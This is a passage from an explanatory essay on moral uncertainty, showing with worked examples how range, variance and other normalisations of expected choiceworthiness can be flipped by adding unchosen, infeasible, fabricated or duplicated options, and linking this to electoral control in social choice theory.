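# Option-set dependence and strategic manipulation of normalised moral aggregation

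## What is being added up, and why must it be rescaled first?

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what one morally ought to do that remains even when one knows all the relevant facts. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give the example of Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four insecticide-treated bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice knows what the nets would do, but she does not know whether she must give the money away, because she is unsure how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. A government considering a carbon tax can be in the same position. Its members may know exactly how much poorer the tax would make people now and how much better off it would make people later, and still not know how to weigh the two groups against each other.

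In one family of answers, the agent lists her options and the moral theories she takes seriously. For each option, she expresses each theory's assessment in a common unit, weights it by how likely she thinks the theory is, and adds up the results. The outcome can depend on features of the two lists that seem irrelevant. Adding an option that nobody would choose, or splitting one theory into several similar ones, can change which of the original options ranks highest. Anyone who controls the lists can then manipulate the verdict. These effects have been studied by philosophers who work on moral uncertainty and by social choice theorists, who ask how to combine many people's preferences into one ranking.

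### Expected choiceworthiness

The sum combines credence and choiceworthiness. Credence is the probability an agent assigns to a moral theory being true. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for an option according to a given theory. Most people already accept that reasons differ in strength. They think, for example, that the reason against murder is much stronger than the reason against lying.

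To maximise expected choiceworthiness is to choose the option with the highest credence-weighted sum of choiceworthiness across theories. Write C(Tᵢ) for the agent's credence in theory Tᵢ and CWᵢ(A) for the choiceworthiness of option A on that theory. The expected choiceworthiness of A is then

EC(A) = Σᵢ C(Tᵢ) × CWᵢ(A).

Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, discusses a case in which an agent can go up or down. On theory T₁, going up is worth 5 and going down 4. On theory T₂, going up is worth 1 and going down 4. If her credence is 0.55 in T₁ and 0.45 in T₂, going up scores 0.55 × 5 + 0.45 × 1 = 3.2, and going down scores 4. The rule selects going down, although going up is better on the likelier theory, because going down is better by three units on T₂ and worse by only one on T₁. An agent who followed the theory she found most likely, as My Favourite Theory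 recommends, would go up.

The main argument for the rule is an analogy with ordinary uncertainty about facts, where the standard advice is to maximise expected value. MacAskill and colleagues argue that we can assign probabilities to moral claims even if moral truths are necessary. Their example is a bet that pays $1 if the 1000th digit of π is a 7. It is either necessarily true or necessarily false that the digit is a 7, but someone who has not worked it out should still pay up to 10 cents for the bet. They also describe a woman who is sure that she must not eat a person but unsure whether chickens count as persons. She cannot tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or what personhood requires, and it would be odd if she had to find out which before deciding whether to eat chicken.

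### Interval scales and the missing unit

The calculation for going up and down took the numbers for T₁ and T₂ at face value. But a theory's numbers are usually assumed to form only what measurement theorists call an interval scale, on which the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary. Temperature is the standard example. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is half as large as a rise from 20 to 40. In Fahrenheit, the same rises are from 50 to 68 and from 68 to 104, or 18 and 36 degrees, so the first is still half the second. The ratio between two differences is therefore the same on both scales. The ratio between two temperatures is not, since 20 is twice 10 but 68 is not twice 50, because the scales have different zero points.

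Choiceworthiness on an interval scale behaves in the same way. If the function CWᵢ represents a theory correctly, so does k × CWᵢ + c for any constant c and any positive k. The ratios come from the theory's ranking of gambles. If an option B is exactly as choiceworthy as a one-in-four chance of A and otherwise C, then B lies a quarter of the way up from C to A, and a theory that ranks all such gambles consistently fixes the relative size of every gap. (Some theories only rank options as first, second, third and so on, and those need other methods.)

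Adding the constant c to every value on one theory doesn't affect the ranking, because it changes every option's score by the same amount. The multiplier k can change the ranking. Dividing T₂'s numbers by ten makes going up worth 0.1 and going down 0.4. The theory is the same, since every ratio of differences on it is unchanged, but going up now scores about 2.80 and going down 2.38, which reverses the verdict. The same reversal occurs whenever the multiplier on T₂ is below about 0.41. Until someone sets the units, a sum across theories has no definite value and the recommendation is undefined.

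Temperature readings are easy to convert from one scale to another because both scales measure the same thing. Moral theories, however, typically include no account of how their values compare with those of a rival theory. Gustafsson compares the situation to currency exchange. Exchanging pounds for yen doesn't require a world currency, but it does require an exchange rate, and any particular rate between moral theories looks arbitrary.

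Calibrating two theories on a case where they agree can produce more than one exchange rate between them. MacAskill and colleagues show this with utilitarianism, which adds up well-being, and prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to gains for the worse off. Both theories imply that saving two people in identical circumstances is twice as good as saving one, so saving one more person might serve as the common measure. Suppose a drug gives each person nine more years, and the prioritarian value of a life is the square root of its length. For people who have lived 16 years, saving one more is worth 9 on utilitarianism and √25 − √16 = 1 on prioritarianism, a rate of nine to one. For people who have lived 64 years, it is worth 9 and √73 − √64, or about 0.54, a rate of about 16.5 to one. Neither theory gives a reason to calibrate on the younger pair rather than the older.

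### Average and total utilitarianism

The choice of a common point can also settle nearly every real decision in advance. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being, and average utilitarianism by well-being per person. They conflict over a change that would quadruple the population but halve average well-being. Total utilitarianism favours the change because total well-being would double, while average utilitarianism opposes it. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) consider two ways of calibrating this pair of theories in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*.

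Suppose we give total and average utilitarianism a common unit by assuming that they agree about worlds with one person, where total and average well-being are equal. In a world of 8 billion people with average well-being w, quadrupling the population and halving the average raises the total by 8 billion × w and lowers the average by w/2. The gain on total utilitarianism is therefore 16 billion times the loss on average utilitarianism. An agent should make the change if her credence in total utilitarianism is greater than about one in 16 billion, even if the rest of her credence is in average utilitarianism.

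Suppose instead that the theories agree about differences between worlds of 10¹⁰⁰ people. One unit of average well-being then counts for as much as 10¹⁰⁰ units of total well-being. This reverses the decision, because a credence in average utilitarianism of about two in 10⁹⁰ is now enough to rule out the change. The two theories would be evenly matched here only if the agent calibrated them at a population of 16 billion, which has no special significance in either theory.

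Some philosophers conclude that the theories cannot be compared at all. John Broome wrote in *Climate Matters* (2012) that expected value can therefore rarely help with uncertainty about value. Others have looked for a way to set the units without letting one theory determine the decision.

### Equal say

Normalisation means rescaling each theory's numbers so that a chosen statistic is equal for all theories. The usual motive is equal say, the aim that theories held with equal credence should have equal influence on decisions. On either calibration of average and total utilitarianism, the choice of unit overwhelmed the agent's credences. Equal say would restore the influence of the credences. It would also limit fanaticism, in which a theory with tiny credence controls the verdict because it assigns enormous stakes.

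A good objection to giving theories equal say is that fairness is something people owe to other people, and nobody can treat a theory unfairly, except perhaps by giving it too little credence. If a decision matters little on one theory and a great deal on another, an accurate calculation ought to reflect that. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether equal say bears on how theories really compare, but they think it clearly matters for two more modest projects. One is deciding how to scale theories for the purpose of choice, even if their true relation is different. The other is finding a workable common scale when there is no true relation to discover. The objection has much less force against the second project, because if there is no fact about which theory has the higher stakes, equal treatment can't misrepresent it.

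### The normalised score

Most of the arguments about normalisation concern a single formula. Let R be a reference set, meaning the options over which the normalising statistic is computed, and let sᵢ(R) be a measure of how widely theory Tᵢ's values are spread over R. The normalised score of an option A is

N(A) = Σᵢ C(Tᵢ) × CWᵢ(A) / sᵢ(R).

Dividing by s removes the arbitrary unit. If someone multiplies all of a theory's values by ten, the spread also grows tenfold and the quotient stays the same. A theory on which all the options in R are equally choiceworthy has a spread of zero. If R includes every option the agent can choose, such a theory cannot affect the choice, so the usual convention is to leave its values unchanged.

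Range normalisation makes the gap between the best and worst options the same size for every theory, so sᵢ(R) is the highest value of CWᵢ in R minus the lowest. In this field the rule comes from Ted Lockhart's *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000), where he calls it the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories. Lockhart defended it by comparing it to democratic elections, which count every vote equally however strongly voters feel. Economists already knew the method as the zero-one rule for comparing different people's utilities.

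Variance normalisation sets the variance of each theory's values over the options to the same size. The variance is the average squared distance of the values from their mean. Because it is in squared units, the number to divide by is its square root, the standard deviation. With n options in R, counted equally, and mean value mᵢ,

sᵢ(R) = √[ (1/n) × Σ (CWᵢ(X) − mᵢ)² ], summed over every option X in R.

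Cotton-Barratt and colleagues introduced this rule to the debate.

A case from MacAskill and colleagues illustrates the problem that both rules correct. The agent has credence 0.5 in each of two theories, and the three options also form the reference set.

| Option | T₁ | T₂ | Raw sum | Range-normalised | Variance-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0.50 | 1.11 |
| B | 9 | 90 | 49.5 | 0.90 | 2.00 |
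| C | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 1.11 |

C has the highest raw sum, but only because the scores for T₂ happen to go up to 100 and those for T₁ to 10. After either correction, the winner is B, which is nearly the best option on both theories.

The rules agree here because the two theories are mirror images, but they can disagree. Suppose an agent has credence 0.4 in a theory on which four options are worth 10, 0, 10 and 0, and credence 0.6 in a theory on which they are worth 4, 10, 0 and 5. Both ranges are 10, and range normalisation favours the first option over the second by 0.64 to 0.60. The standard deviations are 5 and about 3.56, so variance normalisation shrinks the first theory's values more, and the second option wins by 1.68 to 1.47. The range rule uses only a theory's two extreme values, whereas the variance rule uses all four, and the first theory has the larger standard deviation because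 all its options sit at one extreme or the other.

Amartya Sen, writing about the zero-one rule, and Andrew Sepielli, writing about Lockhart's principle, both objected that equalising the range is arbitrary when other statistics are just as symmetrical. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues respond by trying to define equal influence precisely. A theory on which all options are equally choiceworthy has no influence, so they measure a theory's influence by its distance from such a flat theory. If each option is one axis of a space and each theory a point in it, the straight-line distance to the nearest flat theory is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal distance means equal variance. The argument is weakened by its dependence on this measure of distance, since using the largest gap on any single axis gives the range rule instead. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that straight-line distance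 is not obviously the right measure, and they add a second argument, from voting power, that also favours variance on what they consider its most natural version.

### Available options and the reference set

Neither rule specifies which options belong in R. The reference set may contain only the available options, meaning those the agent can choose now, or many more, and the difference can decide the outcome. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe Sophie, who can lie to a murderer at her door to save her family. She has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. If R includes every option she might ever face, a lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as forcing ten billion people into agony is on the utilitarian one. Sophie must then tell the truth, even if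 her credence in absolutism is only 0.000001%.

If the range is instead computed over only the two options at the door, the gap between lying and not lying becomes one unit on each theory, and lying wins by 0.99 to 0.01. The two calculations differ only in their reference set. Sophie's credences, her available options and each theory's assessment of those options are the same in both. Recomputing the scale from the options in each decision is called narrow normalisation, and fixing it once over all decisions the agent might face is called broad normalisation.

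The score N(A) therefore depends on a list of options, which determines every sᵢ(R), and a list of theories, which determines the terms of the sum and the credence attached to each. What happens to the verdict when the option list changes, and when the theory list changes?

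## How can an option nobody would choose change which theory wins?

Suppose two theories disagree about options A and B. T₁ ranks A above B by a gap of g₁ = CW₁(A) − CW₁(B), and T₂ ranks B above A by a gap of g₂ = CW₂(B) − CW₂(A). Subtracting B's normalised score from A's gives

N(A) − N(B) = C(T₁) × g₁ / s₁ − C(T₂) × g₂ / s₂.

A therefore wins only if

C(T₁) × g₁ / s₁ > C(T₂) × g₂ / s₂.

Adding a third option to the reference set leaves both credences and both gaps as they were, so it can affect the comparison only through the spreads s₁ and s₂. Each spread is a divisor, which means that raising a theory's spread weakens that theory. Rearranging the condition gives the limit on how far T₁'s spread can grow relative to T₂'s before A loses:

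s₁ / s₂ < (C(T₁) × g₁) / (C(T₂) × g₂).

Adding an option doesn't change the right-hand side. If the new option raises the ratio of spreads above that value, B overtakes A, even if the new option scores far below both A and B.

All this assumes that the new option doesn't change how either theory values A and B. But *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* notes that, on many moral views, the choiceworthiness of an option may depend on what else the agent could do. On such a view, a new option can be a good reason to reconsider the old ones. An irrelevant option gives no such reason, because by definition nobody chooses it and it leaves every theory's values for the other options unchanged.

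### A promise and a secret

An agent has promised to visit a friend this afternoon. Option A is to keep the promise, and option B is to break it and help a stranger instead. She has credence 0.6 in T₁, on which loyalty matters a great deal, and 0.4 in T₂, on which only the amount of good she does matters. A is worth 10 and B is worth 0 under T₁, and the values are reversed under T₂. Both theories have a range of 10, so A wins under range normalisation by 0.6 to 0.4.

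She then notices option D, which is to reveal a friend's secret to a third person who would benefit modestly from hearing it. T₁ assigns this a value of −90, and T₂ assigns it 5. T₁'s range is now 100, while T₂'s is still 10. A's score falls to 0.6 × 10/100 = 0.06, B's remains 0.4, and D comes last with −0.54 + 0.20 = −0.34. Under the rule, she should now break her promise because she could also betray a confidence, even though she is not going to betray it.

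B wins whenever T₁ values D below −5, so D doesn't have to be as bad as −90. The right-hand side of the rearranged condition is 6/4 = 1.5, so A wins as long as T₁'s range is less than 15. The range reaches 15 when T₁ values D at −5, where A and B tie at 0.4.

The more confident the agent is in T₁, the lower D's value on T₁ must be to flip the verdict. At a credence of 0.99, it would have to be below −980. For any credence short of certainty, some value is low enough, unless there is a limit to how bad an option can be on T₁. Normalisation was supposed to limit fanaticism, but here a theory with 1% credence can win because its rival assigns D a very low value.

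Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, objects that Lockhart's version of the range rule makes the ranking of two actions depend on which other actions are available.

A defender of the rule could reply that D is informative. Next to a betrayal worth −90, the difference between keeping and breaking a promise looks small on T₁, so perhaps T₁ should give way. Economists have made a similar point about comparing people. Dhillon and Mertens's *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999) derives the range rule from weakened versions of Kenneth Arrow's axioms for social choice. It quotes an argument that we can tell whose preference between two alternatives is stronger only by looking at how each person ranks those two against other alternatives.

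This is a good reason to base a scale on more than A and B. But it doesn't justify the reversal, because betrayal was just as wrong on T₁ before the agent noticed that she could commit it. If the wrongness of betrayal shows that broken promises matter little on T₁, it already showed this when only A and B were on the list.

### The same case under variance normalisation

Variance normalisation gives the same reversal.

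| Rule | Reference set | s₁ | s₂ | Score of A | Score of B | Score of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | A, B | 10 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | – |
| Range | A, B, D | 100 | 10 | 0.06 | 0.40 | −0.34 |
| Variance | A, B | 5 | 5 | 1.20 | 0.80 | – |
| Variance | A, B, D | 44.97 | 4.08 | 0.13 | 0.98 | −0.71 |

Under the range rule, D only weakens T₁, but under the variance rule it also strengthens T₂. D lies exactly halfway between A and B on T₂, so including it lowers T₂'s standard deviation from 5 to about 4.08, which raises B's score from 0.80 to 0.98. The flip therefore starts slightly earlier, once D's value on T₁ falls below about −4.68.

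### Deleting dominated options

The obvious defence is to delete dominated options before computing the scale. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every theory and better on at least one. B dominates D because it scores 0 rather than −90 on T₁ and 10 rather than 5 on T₂. Deleting D restores both ranges to 10, and A wins again.

In *Quantifying Inefficiency*, Gonczarowski and Segev (2024) develop a version of this defence for groups of people. They scale each person's utilities by their range over the Pareto frontier, then measure how far each alternative falls short of the best one. The frontier contains the alternatives, and lotteries over alternatives, that nothing else dominates. Adding or removing dominated alternatives doesn't change the measured shortfall of any other alternative. They report that Arrow criticised the ordinary range rule in 1951 for lacking a property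 of this kind and called it "extremely unsatisfactory". A natural rationale for their approach is that the scale should reflect what people have at stake in their real conflicts, and nobody has a reason to insist on a dominated alternative.

The defence fails if T₂ values D at 11 instead of 5, perhaps because the secret would do the third person slightly more good than an afternoon's help would do the stranger. D is now the best option on T₂, so neither A nor B dominates it and it stays on the list. T₁'s range is 100 and T₂'s is 11. A scores 0.06, B scores 0.36 and D scores −0.14, so B still wins and D still comes last. The variance rule gives the same order, with scores of 0.13, 0.81 and −0.31. The deletion rule keeps D as long as D beats B on T₂ by even the smallest margin, however terrible D is on T₁.

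This weakness can also arise with options that aren't monstrous on any theory. Menton (2010), in *Normalized Range Voting Broadly Resists Control*, gives an example from voting in which all the scores are moderate. Fifteen voters score three candidates from 0 to 2, and the system stretches each voter's scores to fill that range. Seven voters give 2 to a and 0 to the others. Four give 2 to b and 0 to the others. The last four give 2 to c, 1 to b and 0 to a. Candidate a wins with 14 points, b has 12 and c has 8.

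Suppose c, who came last, withdraws. The last four voters' remaining scores are 0 for a and 1 for b, and the system rescales the 1 to a 2. This raises b to 16 points and first place. The arithmetic is the same for three moral theories with credences of 7/15, 4/15 and 4/15. Four voters rank c first, so no other candidate dominates c. Neither deleting dominated candidates nor scaling over the Pareto frontier would therefore have prevented the reversal.

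### Unavailable and fabricated options

D is feasible, but the agent doesn't choose it. The reference set might also include infeasible options, or fabricated ones that someone has described or valued falsely.

Let E be the option of undoing a betrayal that the agent committed years ago. T₁ values E at 100 and T₂ values it at 5. If E were available, it would win under range normalisation with a score of 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. But nobody can change the past, so the real choice is still between A and B. If the reference set includes E anyway, T₁'s range is 100, and B beats A by 0.40 to 0.06. A and B get the same scores as when the agent added D. The scores also match under variance normalisation, because 100 is as far above the midpoint of A and B on T₁ as −90 is below it. T₁ loses influence over the actual decision because the reference set includes an impossible option that T₁ values highly.

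Under range normalisation, an available option couldn't have this effect. An available option that raised the top of T₁'s range would score 0.6 more than B on the T₁ side and at most 0.4 less on the T₂ side, so it would beat B. If infeasible options also count, adding an option that is very good according to a theory can weaken that theory, as can adding one that is very bad.

Deleting dominated options does not help against E and can make matters worse. E is impossible and A is possible, but E is better than A on both theories, so a rule that scales over the Pareto frontier of all the counted options leaves A off the frontier. The frontier then runs from B to E, and T₂'s range over it is only 5, which doubles the weight of T₂, the theory that counts against A. A still scores 0.06, but B now scores 0.8.

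Any method that sets its scale using more than the available options has to decide which unavailable options to count. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) distinguishes between the menu a group must choose from and the alternatives outside it. One rule it considers gives people weights that don't depend on the menu, but those weights can still change when people change their preferences over some alternatives outside the menu.

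A fabricated option can be imaginary, or it can be a real option with a false value. Suppose revealing the secret would really be worth −4 on T₁. T₁'s range is then 14, and A beats B by 0.43 to 0.40. If someone exaggerates the harm to the friend and the agent records the value as −6, the range becomes 16, A's score falls to 0.375, and B wins, even though the agent was never going to reveal the secret. Variance normalisation gives the same two verdicts.

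An agent who checks her facts can catch the exaggeration, and a rule about which options to count can exclude E. Neither precaution addresses the original D, because it was a real option and was accurately valued.

### Who might change the list

Social choice theorists distinguish two ways of attacking an election. Voters can misreport their preferences, which is called manipulation, or someone who runs the election can change its structure, which is called control. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (Chavrimootoo, Clingerman and colleagues, 2026) defines a form of control in which the organiser can add candidates from a pool of extras. Everyone's votes already cover the whole pool and stay the same when candidates are added. The organiser asks whether adding some of the extras would make a chosen candidate win or, in the destructive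 version, stop a chosen candidate from winning.

A third party who offers choices to a morally uncertain agent is in a similar position to the organiser. This might be a consultant who drafts a committee's options or an employer who sets out what an employee may do. A consultant who favours B can add a sincere proposal that is terrible by T₁'s standards and wait for the committee to reject it. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post about combining utility functions, raises the concern that the range rule is open to extortion because it gives weight to the worst possible outcome. Someone could exploit the rule by giving the agent the means to do something appalling by T₁'s standards. She would refuse, but T₁ would lose influence over her choice among the other options.

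Menton shows that under plain range voting, which adds up the scores as voters gave them, an organiser can't turn a loser into the winner by adding candidates, because the existing totals stay the same. Normalisation removes that immunity. Menton also shows that working out which candidates to add under normalised range voting is NP-hard, so there is very unlikely to be an efficient method that works in every case. But that result applies when there may be many voters and the organiser has to choose from a fixed pool. It gives little protection to an agent with two theories, because someone who is free to devise an option needs only one like D.

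Someone who wants T₂ to prevail has an incentive to fill the list with options that are terrible on T₁ and unremarkable on T₂. An honest advocate of T₁ can accidentally reduce its influence over whether to keep the promise by persuading the agent that revealing the secret would be even worse than it seemed. She would do better to exaggerate how bad it is to break the promise. If the agent came to believe that B is also worth −90 on T₁, the gap between A and B would span T₁'s whole range, and A would win by its original margin of 0.2.

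MacAskill and colleagues argue that misreporting of this kind is not a problem for moral uncertainty. Theories are not agents and can't conceal their rankings, so a decision-maker who misstates a theory's ranking "deceives only herself". They are replying to a worry about narrow normalisation. It violates Contraction Consistency, which requires the set of best options to stay the same when other options are removed, and in voting such violations encourage tactical voting.

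The reply works for an agent who lists her own options and values them accurately. It is less convincing if she relies on other people to tell her what her options are and what effects each would have, because those people can deceive her. It doesn't apply when someone adds a real option and describes it truthfully, because that involves no deception.

The agent can also change the verdict herself. If she already wants to do B, she can keep thinking of alternatives until she finds one that has the same effect as D, without believing anything false. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* warned that any method that enumerates possible actions is often intractable, or else "exploitable by adversarial enumeration". An honest but incomplete list can produce the same result. Two people with the same credences, facing the same situation, may reach opposite verdicts because only one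 of them thought of revealing the secret.

### Which additions are harmless

Under range normalisation, adding an option has no effect if its value lies between the existing best and worst values on every theory. In the original choice between A and B, adding any number of options worth between 0 and 10 on both theories leaves the scores of A and B unchanged. An option outside those bounds changes the scores, but it doesn't change the theories' relative weights if it increases every theory's range by the same factor. For example, an atrocity worth −90 on both T₁ and T₂ raises both ranges to 100, and A still beats B by 0.06 to 0.04. The ranking can change only if the theories differ about how extreme the new option is, and even then it stays the same if the ratio of ranges is below its limit.

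Economists have turned a narrower form of this protection into an axiom. An alternative is redundant if some lottery over the others is just as good for everyone, as with an exact duplicate. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) extends a condition from Dhillon and Mertens, under which preferences about redundant alternatives must not affect how society ranks the rest. Range normalisation satisfies this condition because a lottery can't be better than the best option it might produce or worse than the worst.

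Variance normalisation has a stricter test. Suppose there are n options, and a new one lies z standard deviations from their mean on some theory. Adding it multiplies that theory's variance by

n/(n + 1) × (1 + z²/(n + 1)).

The first factor is the same for every theory, so the relative weights stay the same only if the new option is the same number of standard deviations from the mean on each theory, whether above or below. Otherwise, the theory on which the new option is more standard deviations from the mean loses relative weight. The atrocity worth −90 on both theories doesn't change the relative weights, because it is 19 standard deviations below the mean on each.

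Adding an ordinary option can change the winner. Suppose the agent's credences are 0.52 in T₁ and 0.48 in T₂, and she adds an option F that is worth 1 on T₁ and 5 on T₂. Under range normalisation, A still beats B by 0.52 to 0.48. Under variance normalisation, T₁ loses weight relative to T₂ because F is away from the mean on T₁ but exactly at the mean on T₂. B now beats A by about 1.18 to 1.16, and F comes last with 0.70. Neither A nor B is better than F on both theories, so removing dominated options would not remove F.

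Adding a coin toss between two existing options can change which theory wins. Suppose the options are A, B and C, where C is worth 0 on both theories, and the agent has credence 0.49 in T₁ and 0.51 in T₂. B wins under both rules. She then adds the option of tossing a fair coin to decide between A and C, which is worth 5 on T₁ and 0 on T₂. B still wins under the range rule. Under the variance rule, the coin toss is about 0.35 standard deviations from the mean on T₁ and 0.71 on T₂, so T₂ loses weight relative to T₁ and A narrowly overtakes B. Deleting dominated options would undo this reversal, because A dominates both C and the coin toss.

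## Does it matter how many copies of an option are counted?

Every option added so far differed in value from the existing ones on at least one theory. Adding a duplicate, an option that every theory values exactly as it values an existing one, can still change the winner under some rules, because those rules depend on how many options there are.

Suppose an agent could lie in a letter, in black or blue ink, and the colour doesn't matter on any theory in which she has credence. She could list the lie as one option, "lie", or as two, "lie in black ink" and "lie in blue ink". The range of a theory's values is the same for both lists, because the highest and lowest values don't depend on how many options share them. But a mean or a variance is an average over options, so the lie counts once on the first list and twice on the second.

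### A reference for a friend

A company asks the agent whether her friend has ever lost a job for misconduct, and she knows he has. She can tell the truth (A), decline to answer (B) or lie (C). She has credence 0.75 in T₁, on which honesty matters most, and 0.25 in T₂, on which only the consequences matter. On T₂, lying is worse than declining because the company might find out.

| Option | T₁ (credence 0.75) | T₂ (credence 0.25) |
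|---|---|---|
| A: tell the truth | 10 | 0 |
| B: decline to answer | 6 | 10 |
| C: lie | 0 | 5 |

Both ranges are 10, so under range normalisation A beats B by 0.75 to 0.70. Variance normalisation also picks A. But if she lists the lie separately for each pen she owns, the variance rule gives these results:

| Ways of lying on the list | s₁ | s₂ | Score of A | Score of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
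| 1 | 4.11 | 4.08 | 1.83 | 1.71 | A |
| 2 | 4.24 | 3.54 | 1.77 | 1.77 | Tie |
| 3 | 4.12 | 3.16 | 1.82 | 1.88 | B |

With one pen she should tell the truth, and with three she should decline to answer. Lying never wins, because declining is better on both theories. The range rule picks A throughout.

A beats B only if s₁/s₂ is less than (0.75 × 4)/(0.25 × 10) = 1.2. The lie is at the mean on T₂, so each extra copy lowers T₂'s standard deviation and gives T₂ more weight. On T₁ the lie is far below the mean, and extra copies barely change the standard deviation. With two ways of lying, the variances are 18 and 12.5 and the ratio of standard deviations is exactly 1.2, so A does not beat B.

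Copies have a limited effect here. The ratio stays below about 1.65 however many pens the agent owns, so the number of copies matters only if her credence in T₁ is between about 0.72 and 0.80. By contrast, an option like revealing the secret could outweigh any credence short of certainty if it were bad enough.

Deleting dominated options would also solve the problem in this case, because it would remove every version of the lie. It doesn't help when the duplicated option is a reasonable compromise. Suppose an agent has credence 0.4 in a theory about loyalty and 0.6 in a theory about doing good. She can visit a friend all afternoon, worth 10 and 0 on the two theories, or volunteer all afternoon, worth 0 and 10. She can also phone the friend and then volunteer, worth 8 and 5. Under the variance rule, phoning narrowly beats volunteering, by 1.476 to 1.470. If she lists phoning from the kitchen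 and phoning from the garden as two options, volunteering wins by 1.70 to 1.68. The compromise loses because it is listed twice, and deleting dominated options wouldn't prevent this, since no option dominates another.

Merging exact duplicates before the calculation would not help if the options differed slightly. Suppose the friend enjoys the call slightly more when she is in the garden, and walking there takes a few seconds from her volunteering. The values might then be 8.01 and 4.99 instead of 8 and 5. The two calls are no longer duplicates, neither dominates the other, and volunteering wins again. To merge near-duplicates as well, she would have to decide how similar two options must be, and a chain of small differences could link options that are nothing alike.

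### Five ways of setting the scale

*Intertheoretic utility comparison* tests five normalisations against duplicate options, and only max-min, also called the range rule, is unaffected by them. Max-mean equalises the gap between a theory's best option and its average option, and mean-min equalises the gap between its average and worst options. The mean-difference rule equalises the average gap between two options picked at random, and the variance rule equalises the variance. A companion post, *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory*, lists being unaffected by duplicates as an axiom, under the name cloning indifference.

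In the example of the reference for a friend, the ratio s₁/s₂ changes as follows when the agent lists more ways of lying. A wins when the ratio is below 1.2.

| Rule | 1 way of lying | 2 ways | 3 ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min (range) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Max-mean | 0.93 | 1.20 | 1.36 |
| Mean-min | 1.07 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Mean difference | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| Variance | 1.01 | 1.20 | 1.30 |

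Under max-mean, mean difference and variance, two ways of lying produce an exact tie, and three produce a win for B. Under mean-min, extra ways of lying increase A's lead, but a second way of telling the truth raises the ratio to 1.73, and B wins.

The post describes max-mean as the most appealing of the five, because the difference between the best an agent could do (the maximum) and what she could expect from acting at random (the mean) measures how much her choice matters. The post still concludes that max-min, though crude, has the best formal properties.

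*Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness* (Leicht 2023) proposes a more recent rule with the same weakness as mean-min. It gives every theory the same total amount of choiceworthiness to distribute over the options. The rule divides each option's value by the sum of the theory's values, none of which may be negative. If every theory's worst option is worth zero, that sum is the number of options multiplied by the gap between the mean and the minimum, so the relative weights are the same as under mean-min. In the reference case, with a fixed sum of 1, A wins by 0.47 to 0.45. If a second way of telling the truth is added as an option, B wins by 0.34 to 0.29.

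Leicht recognises the problem and illustrates it with an agent who first chooses between lying and not lying, and then between lying today, lying tomorrow and not lying. Suppose the agent has credence 0.6 in a theory that gives everything to lying and 0.4 in one that gives everything to not lying. Lying wins the first choice by 0.6 to 0.4. In the second choice, each lie gets 0.3, so not lying wins with 0.4.

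The fixed-sum rule also depends on the zero point, which is arbitrary on an interval scale. Adding 10 to all of T₁'s values in the reference case doesn't change the theory, but B then wins by 0.43 to 0.33. Leicht allows theories to differ in this way to express how much is at stake. If a theory has no natural zero, however, the agent has to choose one, and that choice decides the outcome.

### Information that makes no difference

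*Intertheoretic utility comparison* also tests the rules on information that is irrelevant according to every theory. The options in this test are policies, which specify what the agent will do in each possible situation. If two situations differ only in an irrelevant detail, it should not matter whether the agent treats them as one situation or two.

Suppose she has credence 0.4 in T₁ and 0.6 in T₂, and tomorrow she will face one of two choices, each with probability one half. She may have to keep or break a promise, where keeping it is better by 10 on T₁ and breaking it is better by 6 on T₂. Or a charity may ask her for a donation, where giving is better by 8 on T₂ and makes no difference on T₁. This gives her four policies. In expected value, planning to keep the promise gains 5 on T₁, and planning to break it gains 3 on T₂. The standard deviation over the four policies is 2.5 on both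 theories. Keeping the promise contributes 0.4 × 5/2.5 = 0.80 and breaking it contributes 0.6 × 3/2.5 = 0.72, so she should plan to keep it.

She now learns that the charity's letter is equally likely to be in blue or black ink. She will see the colour before deciding, so she has eight policies, including giving only if the ink is blue and giving only if it is black. T₁'s standard deviation is still 2.5, but T₂'s falls to about 2.06. Breaking the promise now contributes 0.87, so the two possible ink colours mean that she should plan to break it.

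This happens because the new policies of giving for only one colour get half the benefit on T₂, so its values cluster more closely around the mean. The donation originally contributes 4²/4 = 4 to T₂'s variance. When the two colours are separate, each contributes 2²/4 = 1, for a total of 2. The range doesn't change, because the donation contributes 4 in the original case and 2 + 2 = 4 in the second. Max-mean and mean-min also pass the test, while variance and mean difference fail it.

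The post's author considers this a serious failure because an agent can't leave irrelevant features out of her calculation if they affect the weights. The height of the next animal she sees could affect whether she keeps a promise. This is more troubling than the problem of the duplicate pens because the extra policies are not duplicates. Giving only if the ink is blue is different from always giving and from never giving.

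### The Borda rule

For theories that only rank options, MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda rule from voting theory. On each theory, an option's score is the number of options below it minus the number above it. The agent multiplies each score by her credence in the theory, adds up the results and chooses the option with the highest total. One argument for the rule is that becoming more confident in a theory never leads the agent to choose an option ranked lower by that theory, which can happen with some rival voting methods.

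Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in a theory that ranks A above B and 0.4 in a theory that ranks B above A. A scores 0.2 and B scores −0.2, so A wins. She then notices a third option, B′, which both theories rank just below B. The first theory now ranks the options A, B, B′, and the second ranks them B, B′, A.

- A scores 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4.
- B scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 2 = 0.8.
- B′ scores −0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = −1.2.

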